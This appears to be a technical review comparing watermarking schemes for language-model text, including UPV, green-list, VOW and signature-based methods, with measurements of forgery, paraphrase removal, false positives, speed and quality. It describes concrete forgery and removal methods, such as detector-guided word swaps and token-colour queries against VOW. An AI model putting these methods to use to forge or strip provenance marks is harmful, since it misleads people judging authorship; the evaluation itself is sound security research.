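Milis and colleagues propose publishing only part of the watermark. The provider marks each token with one of two keys, chosen at random with equal probability, and releases a detector for the first key only. It then runs two private checks of its own:

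1. Combine the scores under both keys and test whether the text is watermarked.
2. Compare the two scores. In an untouched text they should be about equal, so a public score far above the private one suggests forgery, and one far below it suggests removal.

Every tested forgery attack guided by the public detector's token scores raised the public score, but the median private score stayed at the level of unwatermarked text. The table shows results for word-swap forgeries when the attacker could see every token's public score. The adaptive attacker knows that the private score is also checked, and stops soon after passing the public detector to avoid a suspicious gap between the two scores.

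| Share of words the forger may swap | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the combined test | Passed both private checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 20%, adaptive attacker | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |

The second check works best against heavy-handed forgery. An adaptive attacker got nearly half of the texts past both checks with a detector, and almost none without one. Milis and colleagues claim only that their scheme limits the provider's liability, not that it is unforgeable.

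The split also weakens public detection, because the public key marks only half the tokens. The public detector missed 9.0% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the combined test. Only the provider and any partners it trusts can run the private checks, so everyone else sees only the public verdict, which the forger can change almost at will.

UPV has no equivalent of the second key. Its generator and detector respond to the same green tokens, so if a forger used the detector's score to find words that really are green, the provider's own count would rise too. A provider could perhaps train two generators, use each for half the tokens and publish a detector for only one. Milis and colleagues got this split to work for green-list, SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max watermarks, but they did not try it with a neural detector. UPV's detector already needs a shared embedding network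 to work well, and the split would leave it with half the signal.

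## Comparing UPV with other watermarks

UPV's main attraction is that anyone can check a text privately, without asking the provider. Its usefulness depends on how well UPV meets the other requirements of a watermark, such as staying detectable after edits and not flagging human writing.

### Survival under editing

Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite watermarked texts once, with the prompt "Rewrite the following paragraph:". The public detector's F1 score fell by 6.7 points on average, to 92.8, and stayed 1.5 points above key-based detection.

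These scores don't show that false positives rose after the rewriting. The public detector then wrongly flagged 10.6% of human texts on average and missed 4.3% of watermarked ones, while key-based detection wrongly flagged 6.8% and missed 10.1%. The public detector therefore scores higher because it flags more texts of both kinds, and key-based detection might score higher if the two had equal false positive rates.

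The worst case was LLaMA-7B at w = 1, where the public detector flagged 18% of human texts and missed 5% of watermarked ones. If 10 of a class's 100 essays were watermarked, a detector with those error rates would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 16 of the 90 human essays, so most of the flagged essays would be human-written.

Liu and colleagues don't explain the extra false positives. They probably either lowered the threshold or had GPT-3.5 rewrite the human texts too, because rewriting only the watermarked texts can't change how a fixed detector classifies the human ones.

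The rewriting test covered only w = 1 and w = 2. At w = 1 the generator looks at the candidate token alone, so there is one fixed green list, and a forger could learn it by counting which words the watermarked model overuses. UPV resisted the forgery attacks only at larger windows, which generally make a watermark easier to remove, so the default of w = 5 would probably do worse in the rewriting test. Liu and colleagues therefore did not show that any single version of UPV resists both rewriting and forgery.

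Luan and colleagues tested UPV in 2026 alongside their own scheme, VOW, and four others. They generated text with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They used the recommended settings for every scheme except VOW, so UPV's window was presumably five tokens. They chose VOW's settings by a search on the same model, which probably gave VOW some advantage.

For the editing tests, an instruction-tuned version of the model answered 500 questions. Luan and colleagues then either swapped 30% of the eligible words (nouns, verbs and so on) for synonyms or had another model paraphrase the whole answer. After the synonym swaps, UPV still detected more than 85% of the texts when they were long enough, as did VOW and the green-list schemes.

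Paraphrasing did far more damage, and no scheme stayed reliably detectable after GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the text. With GPT-5.6 Luna, UPV's detection rate was highest on short texts and fell towards zero as the detector read more tokens. A surviving watermark should become easier to detect with length, so the higher rate on short texts may be partly because the detector flags them too readily.

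Under Liu and colleagues' threat model, a watermark is broken if a rewriting tool consistently removes it more than 90% of the time. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna breaks UPV on longer texts. It also breaks VOW, whose detection rate stayed below 10% after paraphrasing with either tool.

These results depend on the set-up. The green-list schemes did worse here than in an earlier test with the same paraphrasing prompt, and Luan and colleagues could not identify the cause. Still, none of these six watermarks is a good option for someone who needs one to survive a full rewrite.

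### False accusations

Luan and colleagues also ran UPV's public detector on a million unwatermarked web texts of 255 tokens each. It flagged 1,748, or about 0.17%. That is less than half the average rate in the original tests, and the sample is large enough to make the figure precise.

Unlike a green-list operator, UPV's operator can't choose the false-positive rate in advance. At a target of 1 in 100,000, LeftHash, a green-list version that looks back at one token, flagged ten of the million texts, close to VOW's six. If a university checked 10,000 human-written essays, UPV would wrongly flag about 17 at the measured rate, while LeftHash would probably flag none.

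The formula can also fail. SelfHash, a green-list version with a longer window, flagged 136 texts at the same target. UPV's green-token count did much worse, with 7,920 texts scoring above z = 4, about 250 times as many as the normal distribution predicts.

Of the 1,748 texts that the public detector wrongly flagged, 1,437 also scored above z = 4 on the count. Most of the false positives therefore happened to contain unusually many green tokens, and a provider who rechecked them at that threshold would clear only 311. In a dispute, the provider's own evidence would usually support the false accusation unless the provider used a much higher threshold.

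A developer could choose a stricter cutoff by testing the detector on human-written texts, but the measured false positive rate would apply only to similar texts, and the detector would miss more watermarked texts.

### Speed and text quality

UPV was the fastest scheme at detection, taking 7.7 milliseconds to check a 500-token text on a graphics processor. VOW was second at 62 milliseconds, not counting network delays.

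UPV made text generation much slower. Each token took 361 milliseconds with UPV and 25 without a watermark. When the model wrote 32 texts at once, each step took 11.1 seconds instead of 0.03. This was mainly because Luan and colleagues had the generator label the whole vocabulary, roughly 152,000 tokens, at every step.

Liu and colleagues label only the top 20 candidates and report that this adds 1 millisecond per token to GPT-2's usual 30, though their more detailed timings imply about 3. Extending those timings to 152,000 candidates gives only about 25 milliseconds per token, so much of the slowdown probably comes from an inefficient implementation.

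A builder who wants more than 20 candidates can still avoid labelling every token. The cutoff that UPV applies in beam search also works for sampling from the top k tokens, where the software can skip any token whose logit is more than δ below the k-th highest. VOW uses this rule and stops as soon as no remaining candidate could qualify, which takes about 2k labels per generated token. This and a similar shortcut for ordinary sampling cut VOW's time per token from 429 milliseconds to between 31 and 44. The same method should work for UPV, because the generator can label candidates one at a time.

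The evidence on text quality is mixed. In Luan and colleagues' test, UPV's text had a perplexity of 25.5, compared with 5.1 for unwatermarked text and 6.7 for VOW. In four examples that Liu and colleagues printed, scored by a different model, perplexity averaged 7.9 with the watermark and 7.4 without. Luan and colleagues don't explain why UPV's perplexity was so high in their test. Boosting unlikely tokens across the whole vocabulary can't be the only cause, because VOW also did this, with a larger δ, and its perplexity was much lower.

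UPV did much better than LeftHash on tasks with a right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model's accuracy fell from 81.1% without a watermark to 79.0% with UPV and 75.6% with LeftHash. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it fell from 54.9% to 50.0% with UPV (eight fewer tasks solved) and 45.7% with LeftHash.

These results can both be right. Maths and code leave the model few choices, so the watermark rarely changes a token. The perplexity test used open-ended news text, where the watermark can change many more tokens. A provider that mainly serves programmers might hardly notice UPV's effect, but one whose customers write prose should test it on its own model first.

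### Checking with the provider's help

A green-list watermark with a private detector is the simplest alternative and adds little computation to text generation. However, anyone who wants to check a text has to send it to the provider and trust the answer.

VOW keeps the secret key with the provider but removes most of the need for trust. The checker's software breaks the text into windows of three tokens, and the last token's colour depends on all three. For each distinct window x, the procedure is:

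1. The checker hashes x to an element H(x) of a mathematical group, raises it to a random power r, and sends the result H(x)^r to the provider.
2. The provider raises this to its secret key s and returns H(x)^(rs). It also sends a proof, covering the whole batch, that it used the key it had publicly committed to.
3. The checker undoes the power r to get H(x)^s and hashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. The token is green if the number is below γ.

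The random power hides the text, so the exchange reveals only the number of windows. The checker counts the green tokens and computes the result locally. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a wrong answer as correct. The checker also keeps a record that a court or auditor could verify later without the provider's help. The main practical drawback is data traffic of about 13.5 times the size of the text.

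A checker using UPV doesn't need the provider at all, but gets less proof. Although two people with the same detector will get the same result, Luan and colleagues point out that nothing cryptographically ties the detector network to the provider's marking procedure.

VOW is vulnerable to forgery because every checker, including a forger, learns the colour of each token. Luan and colleagues wrote forgeries with an unwatermarked model. At each step, they asked the service for the colour of the most likely next token. If it was red, they asked about the second most likely and used that if it was green. Otherwise, they used the most likely token. When half of all tokens are green, this method picks a green token 75% of the time, or about 225 times in a text of 300 tokens. Fewer than 190 are enough to pass at an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

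All 1,000 forgeries passed, and the attack needed about 1.5 queries per token. The forgeries were nearly as fluent as genuine watermarked text, with a perplexity of 5.7 against 5.2. When the detection service revealed each token's colour, the same attack succeeded every time against LeftHash and 90% of the time against SelfHash. A provider that can see the submitted text can watch for suspicious variants, but VOW's blinding hides them, so its provider can only limit how many queries each user makes.

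PVMark (Duan, Xiang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) also has the provider prove that it ran a keyed detector correctly. According to Luan and colleagues, the text is a public input to the proof. The method therefore works for published articles but not for confidential documents.

### Watermarks built on digital signatures

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents the final version of a scheme whose first draft appeared in October 2023. The scheme hides a digital signature in the text. The language model writes a short opening block normally, then the software signs a hash of that block with a secret key and encodes the signature as at least 328 random-looking bits. For every one or two bits, the model generates the next block repeatedly until the block's hash matches those bits.

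Anyone with the public key can recompute the hashes, read the signature and verify it. The method requires a lot of text, and the signature needed about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that, unless someone breaks the signature scheme, any text the detector accepts must contain a passage of genuine output at least as long as the opening block. This guarantee is weak when the block is only 16 characters long. The signature covers only the opening, so a forger could copy a genuine opening, read the signature bits that follow it, and generate new text whose hashes match those bits. A longer opening would force the forger to copy more.

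The watermark is also fragile. Each block's hash depends on the blocks before it, so one edit near the start can scramble most of the signature. In tests by Luan and colleagues, the scheme detected 97.4% of unedited 1,000-token texts but failed after both synonym swaps and paraphrasing.

The two teams disagree about its effect on text quality. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 texts for each setting and found no clear difference from unwatermarked text. They avoided perplexity because it can favour repetitive writing. Luan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1,885 and a GSM8K score of 1.4%, and the sample they print is close to gibberish.

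The choice of model may explain part of this. The proof that the watermark preserves text quality assumes that every block offers the model enough plausible alternatives, and Luan and colleagues used a smaller model with less random sampling. The GPT-4 Turbo grades are also weak evidence, since they varied widely and averaged at most 40 out of 100 even for unwatermarked text.

In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) try to combine a proof against forgery with tolerance for edits. They divide the text into blocks, each carrying a signature for the block before it. The software signs a digest of each block that lets anyone check whether another block is close to the original. A lightly edited block still passes, but a block fails if it differs too much from everything the model wrote.

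A small edit, such as changing a name, can still reverse a sentence's meaning. Lin and colleagues address this with a version that also recovers the original wording, so a reader can see what someone changed. This would be useful in a defamation case, where UPV's detector could only show that the altered text was watermarked.

The construction is theoretical so far. The proofs cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which would misalign the blocks. They also don't cover forgery of the last block. The publicly detectable version builds on the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues and tolerates a smaller share of errors than the secret-key version. Because each block must carry a digest as well as a signature, this version would presumably need even more text.

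The table compares these options, using measurements by Luan and colleagues where they exist. The unwatermarked model took 25 milliseconds per token and scored 81.1% on GSM8K.

| Scheme | Who can check a text | Protection against forgery | False positives per million | Marking time per token | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPV | Anyone, offline | Resisted two simple attacks at larger windows | 1,748 | 361 ms | 79.0% |
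| Green list (LeftHash), private detector | Key holder | Fails if the service reveals token colours | 10 | 27 ms | 75.6% |
| VOW | Anyone, if the provider answers | Fails if a forger can make enough queries | 6 | 31–44 ms | 78.0% |
| Signature | Anyone, offline | Proved, but allows copied openings | Not measured | 181 ms | 1.4% |
| Robust signature | Anyone, offline | Proved, but allows small edits | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

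VOW looks like the better choice for a company that wants to check short, confidential documents, as long as the provider cooperates, because it produces far fewer false positives and leaves a record that others can verify. UPV makes most sense when the checker must work offline on texts too short to hold a signature, and when a false positive leads only to a closer look. Neither is a good basis for holding a provider responsible for a harmful text.

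### What providers use

Most watermarks now in commercial use belong to a different family from UPV and the green list. Milis and colleagues say that production systems use methods that preserve the model's word probabilities on average. Their examples include Google's SynthID-Text and Anthropic's version of it.

Quality is one reason to prefer the first approach. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

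UPV is easy to try in research because Liu and colleagues have released their code and made the scheme available in MarkLLM, an open-source watermarking toolkit. Being in a toolkit does not show that any provider uses it on real traffic.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings. Anthropic also warns that a detected mark doesn't prove authorship, because Claude may only have proofread or translated the text. This also applies to UPV, whose detector can't distinguish a model's own ideas from its rewording of someone else's.

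Anyone can check a file's signed label with Anthropic's free tool, but the text detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. For now, a student who wants to contest an accusation would need help from someone with access.
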